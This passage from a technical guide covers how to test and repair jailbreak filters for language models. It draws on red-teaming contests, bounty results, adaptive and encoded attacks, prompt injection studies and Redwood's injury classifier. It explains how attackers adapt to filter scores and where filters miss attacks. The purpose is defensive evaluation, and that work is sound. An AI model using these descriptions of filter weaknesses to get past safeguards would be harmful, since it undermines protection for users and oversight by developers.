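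Designers can also build knowledge of an attack into a filter. Before scoring, the software decodes the encoding used in the test. Without that step, the filter caught 7% of the encoded prompts instead of 100%. The 100% is good evidence of how the filter handles that encoding, but almost none of how it would handle one the designers hadn't planned for.

### When a guarantee meets a new strategy

*Conf-Guard* sets its threshold so that, with a probability the operator chooses, the filter stops an attack conversation before the user sees a harmful answer. If the operator wants to stop at least a share *γ* of attacks and has *n* example attacks, the filter must stop at least (*n* + 1)*γ* of them in time. With 100 examples and a target of 90%, that is 90.9, so the filter must stop 91.

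The guarantee holds even for a poor filter, which can meet it by blocking nearly everything. It requires the new attack and the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that they could have arrived in any order with equal probability. This is true of attacks drawn at random from one pool of attackers, but not of a strategy invented after the operator set the threshold.

The researchers set thresholds using 10 of their 13 attack strategies and tested on the other three. The guarantee still held for most filters but sometimes failed, for example with Meta's LlamaPromptGuard 2. They held out only one set of three strategies. The filters had also already been trained, perhaps on attacks like the held-out ones, so this was an easier test than also keeping a family of attacks out of training.

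The same paper includes a sharper contrast for filters that judge answers. Each filter's threshold allowed 5% of harmless conversations to be stopped by mistake, and the generator had instructions to comply with requests. The table gives the share of attack conversations in which a harmful answer got through:

| Filter | Automated attacks, first set | Automated attacks, second set | Attacks written by people |
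|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 3.8% | 13.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 9.6% | 21.2% | 56.2% |

The sets also differed in their harmless conversations and generators, so the attackers may not explain the whole difference in WildGuard's results. Still, a company that tested WildGuard only on the first set would have had little warning of its result on the third.

### Noticing that an attack is new

Operators also want to know when a new kind of attack has arrived. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses the generator's internal signals to compare incoming attack prompts with each known attack method. For each method, it calculates roughly the share of stored prompts that are at least as unusual as the new one. If 4 of 99 stored prompts are at least as unusual, the result is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 5%. A low figure means the new prompt fits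 the method poorly.

The monitor averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and finds the known method that fits best. If even that method fits poorly at three consecutive steps, the monitor raises an alarm and sends later prompts for stricter review. Because every known method must fit poorly to raise an alarm, an attacker who settles on a different known method does not trigger one, although the switch itself occasionally can.

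Qian and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only known attack methods, then tested on methods they had held out. The monitor detected 45.8% of the unseen attack sources, and a version that used the whole history of prompts detected 64.8%. Adding either one to an existing jailbreak detector raised the share of originally successful attacks that were flagged by 7 to 10 percentage points.

These results assume a run of attack prompts that all use the same method. On a real service, attacks arrive from many accounts and are scattered among far more harmless requests, so another system would have to pick out the suspicious prompts first. The monitor also needs 12 prompts from a new method before the earlier ones stop affecting its decision, and an attacker with a reliable method might succeed with fewer.

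## Testing with attackers who adapt

Holding out a family of attacks shows how a filter handles methods its developers didn't train it on, but those attacks are still written before the test begins. A real attacker can send a request, see what the filter does and adjust the next one. To test for that, testers have to keep attacking the finished system.

### Why a fixed test is not enough

A static test estimates what share of a fixed collection of attacks gets past the filter. An attacker who adapts needs only one method that works, so the relevant measure is how long it takes to find one. Suppose an attack involves ten choices with four options each, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations gets through. A static test of 10,000 random combinations has about a 1% chance of including it. An attacker who learns only whether each attempt worked would need about 524,000 tries on average. If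 the attacker can see the filter's score, and each choice affects the score separately, they can find the combination in at most 31 tries by changing one choice at a time.

Real attacks are more complicated, because the effect of one choice depends on the others and most services hide their scores. But even a plain refusal gives the attacker some information to use in the next attempt. A fixed test set can't reproduce this because its prompts are chosen in advance.

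Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that adaptive attacks defeated most of the twelve published defences they tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. A program revised the adaptive attacks after seeing how the agent behaved. For each defence, the researchers recorded the success rates of the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, these averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another model, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the fixed one.

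These defences are not content filters, and the two that are classifiers look for planted instructions instead of harmful text. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the researchers tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. Adaptive attacks also do not defeat every defence. He and colleagues trained their own defence against a simulated attacker, and each of six adaptive attacks on it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

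In an automated test of Anthropic's improved chemical-weapons filters, Sharma and colleagues found that no single way of transforming a prompt got answers to all ten questions. They took this as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks. But in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model with the same type of filter, again on chemical weapons, and according to the company's account, someone found a universal jailbreak within a week.

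Static tests are still useful for ruling out weak filters, since a filter that misses many stored attacks will also miss them when a real attacker sends them. They can also show where to look for weaknesses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's cost estimates, compared random combinations of known jailbreak techniques with combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer. On the two weaker models, the two sets of attacks had very similar patterns of success across harm domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

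### Running a red-teaming programme

People with similar backgrounds are likely to try similar attacks, so testers should recruit a varied group. For their first contest, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. The group included academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers. The researchers counted 183 of them as active, meaning each had sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks. A programme should also include people who can automate the search for attacks, people who know the subject, and speakers of several languages.

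The choice of target questions can change the result a lot. In that contest, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a malicious person would actually need answered. It also helps to let attackers practise on one set of questions and grade the finished attack on another, to see whether it works on questions it wasn't built for.

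Payment influences what attackers look for. The first contest offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered. An answer qualified for payment once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to seek fuller answers. Cunningham and colleagues later raised the maximum to $35,000, shifted rewards towards attacks that answered more questions, and added a 5% bonus for each additional answer with at least 75% of the detail.

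Total payments also give a rough idea of who a contest might attract. The first contest paid out $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour. Some specialists could earn much more elsewhere, so if these participants fail, that is weaker evidence that specialists would fail too.

Attackers should get the same system that users will get, including any software around the filter. The developer should leave the system unchanged during the test, as Anthropic did in its public demo, or record each change and count the results for each version separately. The testers also have to decide how much feedback to give attackers. Telling them which answers are detailed enough, as Anthropic did with the demo's automated grader, makes the test harder for the filter, which is usually better than making it too easy.

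Logs should include every query and answer, the filter's scores and verdicts, the time, the account and the software versions, so that testers can check the grading afterwards. In the demo, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of submissions for one question. Anthropic found in its review that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions.

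Researchers can also use logs to estimate how much time participants spent. Cunningham and colleagues divided time into five-minute blocks and counted those in which a participant sent a query. This method leaves out time spent thinking between queries, but it counts a script running overnight as several hours of effort. For the first contest, Sharma and colleagues adjusted their estimate using participants' own reports and got a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

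Testers should decide before they see any results when they will stop, because the stopping point can change the outcome. In Anthropic's demo, nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. A five-day demo would have ended with no universal jailbreak. A fixed number of hours or queries is a reasonable stopping rule if the testers also report how the effort was divided among participants.

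No single measure is enough. Counting successes per thousand queries lets testers compare testing programmes of different sizes, but it can make automated attacks look harmless. An automated attack that finds one jailbreak in 100,000 queries has a rate of 0.01 per thousand, while a person who finds one in 200 has a rate of 5. The automated attack may still be the greater threat if it finishes overnight at little cost.

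The number of hours to first success is easier to understand, and Ziegler and colleagues used a similar measure for contractors attacking their injury filter. But an average over only successful attackers leaves out everyone who failed. Testers should also report the total hours spent by all participants, the number of successes, and how many people succeeded.

### Anthropic's results from 2025 and 2026

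In Anthropic's first contest, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours across two months attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. Attackers can use several methods together, so Sharma and colleagues also combined the results from each participant's reports. Even then, nobody had fully detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions. The prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be usable, so the result doesn't show that a practical filter would have been as hard to break.

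The public demo in February 2025 drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got the system to answer all eight questions. One had a universal jailbreak, another had what Anthropic considered a borderline case, and the other two didn't meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. The earlier contest produced no universal jailbreaks, but a difference of one is too small to show which system was stronger, especially since the questions and feedback also differed.

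The table compares the number of high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions) with the number of queries for the four systems in the 2026 study by Cunningham and colleagues. It also gives 95% Poisson intervals.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
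| Single exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage exchange filters | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

A Poisson interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit a count of rare, independent events. For 13 events, the expected number could reasonably be between 6.9 and 22.2. Dividing by 695, the number of queries in thousands, gives 0.010 to 0.032 events per thousand queries. For two events, the range is 0.24 to 7.22, and dividing by 226 gives 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand.

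The intervals for the old design and the single exchange filter overlap almost completely. Overlap doesn't mean the two rates are equal, but a direct comparison is inconclusive too. If both systems had the same underlying rate, the exchange filter would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Anthropic would have needed roughly 2.2 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual 5% significance level.

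Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat better evidence, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If the rates were equal, the newer systems would have done at least this well only about 4% of the time. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats queries as independent, when one person may send thousands of queries while developing an attack and then submit several variants of it. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the payments and four of the questions before the last two rounds.

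The final system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest time to a first success among the four systems. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took slightly longer on average, at 33 hours, and the only universal jailbreak found for the single exchange filter took 100 hours. The 30-hour figure is both the fastest and the average time because it comes from a single success, so it is weak evidence of how long another attacker would need.

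Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system in 569,000 queries, but outside experts later found some, which is a further reason for caution. The difference probably came from who was attacking and what tools they used, so the same participants might not have found one even with more hours.

The final system's published result also comes from a bounty programme, the same kind that failed to find universal jailbreaks that existed in its predecessor. The final system may be much stronger, but the absence of a universal jailbreak in that result is mainly evidence of what bounty participants can do. Testers who want to make claims about well-resourced attackers need a separate round with those attackers, and should report its hours and queries in the same detail.

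### Outside tests of deployed systems

Government and independent testers continued to find ways past deployed safeguards in 2026. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of OpenAI's ChatGPT.

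A single time like this is only a rough guide to how hard a system is to break. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, a first success after six hours would fit an average time from about 1.6 to 237 hours. The chance probably isn't constant, because experts build on what they learn. Even so, several teams starting separately would give a much better estimate than one.

At its launch in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also had filters for cyberattacks. SC Media reported the results of attacks on these filters, citing the model's system card, in which the developer describes its safety tests. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that worked on particular tasks, which Anthropic called "simpler, more dual-use tasks". A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none. The security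 firm 10a Labs tried for 20 hours and failed to create ransomware with an older Claude model protected by Fable's safeguards.

After the launch, Amazon reported a way around the cyber filters, and a government ban over the jailbreak took the model out of use for two weeks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic called the jailbreak an edge case involving routine defensive work. That is compatible with the bounty result, since people searching for universal jailbreaks can miss a narrow one or give it little weight. The incident also shows that finding no universal jailbreak may not be enough for a government or customer.

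In July, Timm and colleagues tested four companies' flagship models on requests in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber domains. They assembled 1,000 random attacks from 67 known techniques, plus 500 that one experienced red-teamer designed. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
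|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as the random ones to be universal against Grok, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini, although both sets used the same building blocks. The expert didn't adapt the attacks to any of the four models. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that change in response to the target because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, so the two zeros mean only that those models withstood a demanding test with fixed attacks.

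Anthropic reported after a later release that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. It may still have found less severe ones. On Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4, only level 4 is critical. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. Even a jailbreak that works reliably could score below 4 if, for example, it helps with only a few tasks.

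### When a search finds nothing

A failed search can put an upper limit on how often similar attackers would succeed. If successes arrive at a steady rate and none occurs in *H* hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*H*, by the same reasoning as for a test with zero misses. The final system went 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, so its limit is about one per 580 hours. The limit is about one per 330 hours for the 1,000-hour Fable bounty. For the 20-hour ransomware test, it is about one per seven hours, so a similar team might still break that system in a working day.

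These limits can be less reassuring after a public release. If people as skilled as the bounty participants spent 10,000 hours attacking Fable 5, a rate of one universal jailbreak per 330 hours would produce about 30. The true rate might be far lower, or zero, but we can't establish that from the bounty alone.

The steady-rate assumption can make the filter look stronger than it is. Attackers may make no progress for weeks, then find an idea or a new tool that makes many later attacks easy. Some participants may also keep a working method to themselves, so testers should check the logs for unreported successes.

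For models on which they found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one, if it exists, would cost an attacker at least $14,200. With no successes among 1,000 random attacks, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would need to try at least 333 on average. The dollar figure is based on the cost of testing that many. It is a lower limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. At a success rate of 0.3%, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within their first 100 tries.

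The estimate also applies only to someone who searches that way. An expert might choose better candidates, as the results for Grok and Gemini suggest, and an adaptive search could find attacks that aren't in the pool. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says the two zeros are "not a certificate of safety."

Grading errors can hide successes too. In a check against human labels, Timm and colleagues found that their automated graders missed 23.6% of successful attacks. An attack needed a score of 75% to count as universal, so one that really worked on 80% of requests could easily have gone uncounted. The misses can't have been spread evenly across attacks, because then an attack that worked on every request would have scored only about 76%, yet hundreds of attacks on Grok and Gemini passed. The human-labeled sample also contained no confirmed successes against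 Claude or GPT models, so it can't be used to estimate the graders' miss rate on those models.

A failed search is stronger evidence that a system is secure when the same attackers succeed elsewhere. If Timm and colleagues' attacks had failed on all four models, their zeros would be weak evidence of security, because the attacks might have been poor. Their success against Grok and Gemini shows that the method can find universal jailbreaks when a system is weak enough. Companies can run a similar check by asking attackers to try an older version of the filter with a known weakness, without telling them which version it is. If the attackers don't find that weakness, their failure against the new version is poor evidence that it is secure.

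## Repairing the filter and testing it again

In adversarial training, developers find inputs on which a filter fails, train it on them, and then let the attackers try again. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied attackers for an early project of this kind, describes a repeating cycle in which people find new tricks and the developer retrains the model to counter them.

One round goes as follows:

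1. Attackers search for harmful text that the current filter passes.
2. Other people label what the attackers found, because some of it will turn out to be harmless.
3. The developer retrains the filter on the old data and the new cases, then resets the threshold.
4. Attackers try to beat the retrained filter, and their successes start the next round.

Attackers' submissions need to be labelled, even though the attackers already believe their cases are harmful. When Ziegler and colleagues collected 4,904 passages this way, labellers called only 62% of them clearly harmful. In later tests, labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the attacks, compared with 0.4% of ordinary text. A developer who labels every submission harmful will teach the filter to block harmless text. If the harmless submissions are labelled correctly, the filter can also learn from them where the boundary between harmful and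 harmless text lies.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research published both the results of its 2022 injury filter and a critical reassessment. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The filter had to block any fourth sentence that introduced a new physical injury or revealed that an existing one was worse than it had seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or cut counted as an injury, as did illness and death. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a future AI system might cause, and the team chose them partly because people without special training could recognise them.

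The filter was a small language model with 304 million parameters. Its first training set had 166,210 labelled passages, about 10% of which described injuries. Injuries are rarer in ordinary fan fiction, so the team used simple rules to find likely passages, such as those with the word "sliced" near a weapon but not near food.

The team then attacked the filter in three ways:

- Contractors wrote passages by hand while watching the filter's score. They could submit a passage if they thought it described an injury and the score was below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
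- GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased the handwritten attacks. The team kept the paraphrases that the filter passed and had people label them, which added 12,514 examples.
- Contractors rewrote injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added the 4,904 examples mentioned above.

After each kind of attack, the team trained a new filter on everything collected so far. For every attack added, the team removed one ordinary passage. This kept the amount of data constant, so any improvement had to come from the kind of data.

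### A threshold that blocked a quarter of harmless text

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the lowest threshold that would not noticeably spoil the stories. They asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered continuations, and chose thresholds at which readers liked both about equally. The final filter blocked any sentence with a score above 0.18%, which included 24.5% of harmless sentences.

Such a high false-alarm rate was tolerable because blocking a sentence did almost no harm. The generator produced another one, up to 100 times, and the reader saw only the sentence that passed. Readers preferred the filtered continuation 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

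When a filter blocks a user's question, a chatbot usually refuses instead of trying again. Even if it could try again, few answers might be both safe and correct. In an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, lead author Daniel Ziegler similarly guessed that such a strict threshold would reduce quality more on tasks with less freedom than continuing a story, which can go in many directions.

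Strict thresholds can also favour odd text. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a blog post about the project, shows a set of continuations for a scene with a nuclear bomb. The only one that scored low enough to pass was a note from the story's author to the readers.

### What the training changed

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a miss. With the rewriting tool, the average rose from 13 minutes against the original filter to 26 against the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the 95% interval for the 44 is 31 to 67 minutes.

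In the tool comparison, the team randomly assigned each contractor a filter each day without saying which one it was, and had other people check that the successful attacks described injuries. The doubling is therefore good evidence that the final filter was harder for these contractors to beat.

But the gain is modest for a filter meant to prevent every failure. Contractors with the tool beat the final filter in 26 minutes, not much longer than the 20 minutes they needed to beat the original filter without the tool. So giving attackers a better tool cancelled most of the benefit of the training.

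On ordinary text, the training made no measurable difference:

| Filter | Misses among 2,447 injurious passages | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 25.5% |
| Handwritten attacks added | 3 | 27.0% |
| Paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% |
| Tool-assisted attacks added | 2 | 24.5% |

Two or three misses are too few to rank these filters, even though the team labelled 100,033 passages to find them. Some of the misses were also debatable. In one, a character says, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which could refer to an injury, an illness or a hangover. However, the table shows that the training caused no large loss on ordinary text, despite the removal of thousands of ordinary examples.

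These results also show why developers look for misses on purpose. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that about one in 33,000 continuations that passed the original filter contained an injury, so somebody reading them at random would have had to check tens of thousands to find one. A contractor with the tool took 13 minutes to find one.

### The team's reassessment

In September 2022, Ziegler published a reassessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under the username dmz. It says that the project fell well short of its goal and that the original announcement was too positive.

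The filter still missed some flagrant injuries. In the paper, a researcher using the rewriting tool took about an hour to write a passage in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly, and the filter passed it. After publication, a team member took about 40 minutes to produce a similar case, which the filter gave a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The contractors' successes had mostly been milder, with injuries only implied, so their times are weak evidence of how long it takes to find an obvious failure.

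The filter also hadn't learned much from the attacks. The team checked its scores on tool-assisted attacks held out of training. Labellers had called about two-thirds of them injurious, but the filter gave more than 99% of them a score below 50%. It still caught nearly all the injurious ones at the threshold in actual use, which was far below 50%. Training had apparently raised their scores just enough to pass that threshold, but not enough for the filter to rate them as likely to be injurious.

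The attack data was part of the problem. Many contractors found a simple tactic that worked and used it repeatedly. The team updated the filter only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so a successful tactic could keep working for a long time. The team also told contractors to aim for the lowest possible score on a passage that still counted as an injury, which pushed them towards borderline cases.

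The most serious concern is that passages edited with the tool may have had a recognisable style, and that much of the measured gain came from the filter learning to flag that style instead of getting better at recognising injuries. The later tests used the same tool, so either kind of learning would have improved the results. The team didn't establish which it was, though testing the filter on harmless passages rewritten with the tool could have helped.

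### The proposed remedies

dmz suggests rewarding contractors for flagrant failures rather than low scores. The team could also have collected attacks in many small batches and retrained after each one. A repeated tactic would then have stopped working sooner, and contractors would have had to look elsewhere. Eventually, attacks with a recognisable style would no longer get through, leaving only attacks that looked like ordinary text.

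Ziegler told Filan that the team should have used a narrow definition of failure for testing and a wider one for training. For example, it could have trained the filter to block every hint of injury but counted only clear injuries as misses in testing, which would have given the filter a safety margin. Instead, the team counted ambiguous cases as injuries in both, so the filter had no margin and many of its recorded failures were debatable.

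Training a filter on a broad definition of harm causes more false alarms, as happened with Anthropic's deliberately broad biology filters. False alarms are a bigger problem for a chatbot than for a story generator.

The reassessment's third proposal is to change the task so that only a capable model could fail. In the original task, the filter could miss an injury because it didn't understand the story. The new task would have a narrower rule against vividly described injuries and a generator trained to avoid writing them, so a failure would require some understanding of what an injury is. This suits research on deliberate harm, but for a safety filter it has the same drawback as leaving out injuries that the generator didn't understand.

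### Would a larger model have fixed it?

The filter may have failed because it was too small. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, Jackie must press a button before a timer runs out, or a crate will crush her legs. In the continuation, the timer runs out, and the filter has to infer that she was injured. If it can't, a better model would help more than another round of attacks.

Quintin Pope, a reader of the reassessment, tried one of its flagrant failures on GPT-3. GPT-3 missed the injury when asked directly but spotted it when told to go through the text step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had been designed to beat a different model. A fair test would run the same rewriting tool against GPT-3 and measure how long it took to find a failure.

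Ziegler and colleagues accepted that larger models would have done substantially better, but expected them to have the same basic problem, since even the best models of the time misunderstood things that people grasp. Later experience supports both points. Anthropic built its 2026 filters on far more capable models, and attackers still found serious weaknesses but typically needed tens of hours to find one, though the task and the definition of success were also different. A developer should therefore use the most capable filter it can afford, and test it with attacks designed to beat it before claiming to know how robust it is.

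### When a repair moves the weakness

Retraining can improve a filter on one family of attacks and make it worse on others. This can happen when the retrained filter needs a higher threshold. Suppose an operator allows ten false alarms among 1,000 harmless prompts, and therefore blocks only prompts that score above 0.80. The developer then trains the filter on attacks that contain strings of gibberish, and it starts scoring 15 harmless prompts that contain computer code at 0.90. To stay within the allowance, the operator has to raise the threshold to 0.90. A role-play attack that scored 0.85 both before and after the retraining now gets through.

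In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues published an experiment that measured such trade-offs. They tried to repair MTK, the detector that, on some models, caught almost none of the attacks with machine-optimised strings. MTK relies on comparisons with 1,600 stored prompts, half of them harmful. They replaced 200 of the 800 harmful prompts with new ones in the form of that attack, then refitted the detector and reset the threshold to allow 5% false alarms. As a control, they replaced the same 200 prompts with ordinary harmful ones.

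Each cell gives the detection rate for the target family, followed by the average for the other eleven families:

| Replacement prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Ordinary harmful prompts | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| Prompts in the attack's form | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

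On Llama 3, the repair raised detection of the target family from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Two variants of the repair, which used shuffled or random strings, also detected every target attack, but the average for the other families fell to 72.8% and 76.2%. The main repair raised the average over all twelve families from 72.0% to 75.0%, so reporting only that average would have hidden the drop in the other families.

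On Mistral, the repair reduced detection of the target family and lowered average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. On Llama 2, detection of the other families fell by about five points after the repair, but it fell slightly more in the control, which used ordinary prompts as replacements, so the attack-shaped prompts probably didn't cause the drop.

This research detector stored a fixed number of prompts, so every new example pushed out an old one. Some of the loss may have come from having fewer ordinary harmful examples, so a developer who adds attacks without removing anything might lose less. Repairs don't always create new weaknesses. Ziegler and colleagues found that attacks written against their final injury filter worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that most of the final filter's weaknesses had been there from the start.

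### Many attacks, few strategies

A program can produce thousands of training attacks, but they may all use the same idea. Programs that learn to attack get a reward for each success, so once they find an attack that works, they tend to repeat it with small changes. Redwood's team had this problem in 2022 when it tried to train a language model to attack the injury filter. The model's attacks had little variety, and many were harmless passages that the filter wrongly blocked rather than descriptions of injuries that it missed.

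He and colleagues studied the problem in AI agents, as part of their work on prompt injection. They trained a model to resist attacks from such a program, but those attacks relied mainly on two templates. After the training, the success rate of one family of attacks not included in it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 61.9% to 49.5%.

Averaged over all the unseen fixed attacks, adversarial training cut the success rate from 33.3% to 19.6%, so it carried over to some new attacks. The success rate rose on one family of attacks, but that could be chance, since the whole fixed test had only 420 cases. An adaptive search still succeeded 40.0% of the time against the trained model, down from 57.5% before training, which leaves a serious weakness. The paper concludes that adversarial training stays brittle when its examples lack variety of strategy,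 but these results are more mixed than that.

One remedy is to reward the attacking program for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding. Another language model describes the strategy behind each attack, and the program gets a larger reward if earlier strategies don't explain the attack. To test this, researchers trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase of the search, then tested it against a family of attacks it hadn't seen. With the extra reward, the success rate of those unseen attacks fell from 50% after the first phase to 20% after the fifth. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%.

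The final gap was therefore only five points, and the run with the reward looks better partly because it started so badly. Still, the idea is sensible and fits the injury team's experience with people. Developers should count the distinct strategies in their training data and reward attackers more for a new strategy than for another variant of an old one.

### Adding a second filter

A developer can add a second filter for the family of attacks that the first handles poorly, instead of retraining the first. In the same tests that exposed MTK's weakness, Tehabsim and colleagues found that a crude check for improbable-looking text caught every attack in that family on three of the four models, even when limited to 1% false alarms. The check performed poorly on attacks in fluent prose. The two methods could complement each other without any change to MTK's stored prompts, but false alarms from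 both would count toward the same limit.

The rule for combining two filters determines which errors become rarer. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless text, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 10% | 1% |
| Block if either flags the text | 1% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both flag it | 19% | 0.01% |

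Filters often miss the same attacks, so combining them helps less than it would if their misses were independent. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences and many combinations of them. When used to check the model's answers, Llama Guard reduced the success of five representative attacks by an average of 67.0% and WildGuard by 70.8%. Blocking an answer if either filter flagged it gave a reduction of 83.7%, compared with the roughly 90% expected if their misses had been independent. Using four such filters instead of two raised the reduction only to 87.6%.

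Checking both the request and the answer did better. Using two filters on each side reduced attack success by 94.6% and added about half a second to each response. A more elaborate version reduced it by 97.4% but added over two seconds. On two newer models, these combinations refused 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful. Without the filters, the models had refused none of the 250. A lighter pair of input filters refused only 1.2% and reduced attack success by 85% to 90% on those models.

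Luo and Han used only single-message attacks and chose them for their success against undefended models, so these figures may overstate how well the filter protects against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Cheap screening before a stronger check

Running several large filters on every exchange takes a lot of computing power. A two-stage system uses less, because a first filter that needs little computation checks every exchange, and only those it flags reach a stronger filter. The first filter can have a low threshold, since its false alarms lead to another check instead of a refusal.

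If the cheap filter costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per exchange, the stronger one costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and a share *e* of traffic goes on to the stronger filter, the average cost per exchange is *c*<sub>1</sub> + *ec*<sub>2</sub>. In the first two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues described, the cheap filter cost about a third as much as the stronger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, times that of the stronger filter. The cheap filter accounted for 77% of this average, so the best way to save more was to find a cheaper one.

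Anthropic's researchers used a probe, which calculates a harm score as a weighted sum of the generator's internal activations, using learned weights. The generator already computes these activations as it processes each token. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

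Training a probe to score text as it streams is difficult because each training label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless sentence before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared sentence towards 50%. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training to limit the effect of any single stray score.

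On stored jailbreaks, the probe did almost as well as a separate filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Because the two tend to make different mistakes, the final system combines their scores on the exchanges that the probe forwards, giving the probe 55% of the weight.

| System | Computing cost relative to the oldest design |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% |
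| Single exchange filter | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange filters | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and separate filter together | 3.5% |

The reported 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the single exchange filter, which used the most compute of the four systems. Compared with the oldest design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The two-stage arrangement accounts for part of the reduction. The first two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange filter, but a newer, more efficient model in the second stage accounted for a threefold reduction by itself. Replacing the first stage with a probe, along with the other changes in the final system, then cut compute about eightfold.

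The final system also had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses in red-teaming, though red-teamers found too few weaknesses to rank the systems reliably. Its low cost matters for safety because a company is more likely to keep a cheap filter running on all its traffic.

A two-stage system can still miss an attack that the stronger second stage would have caught. If the first stage flags 40% of an attack family, the whole system can't catch more than 40% of it. Testers should record which stage missed each attack, because retraining the second stage won't help with attacks that never reach it. Only developers with access to the generator's activations can use a probe.

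### A retest checklist

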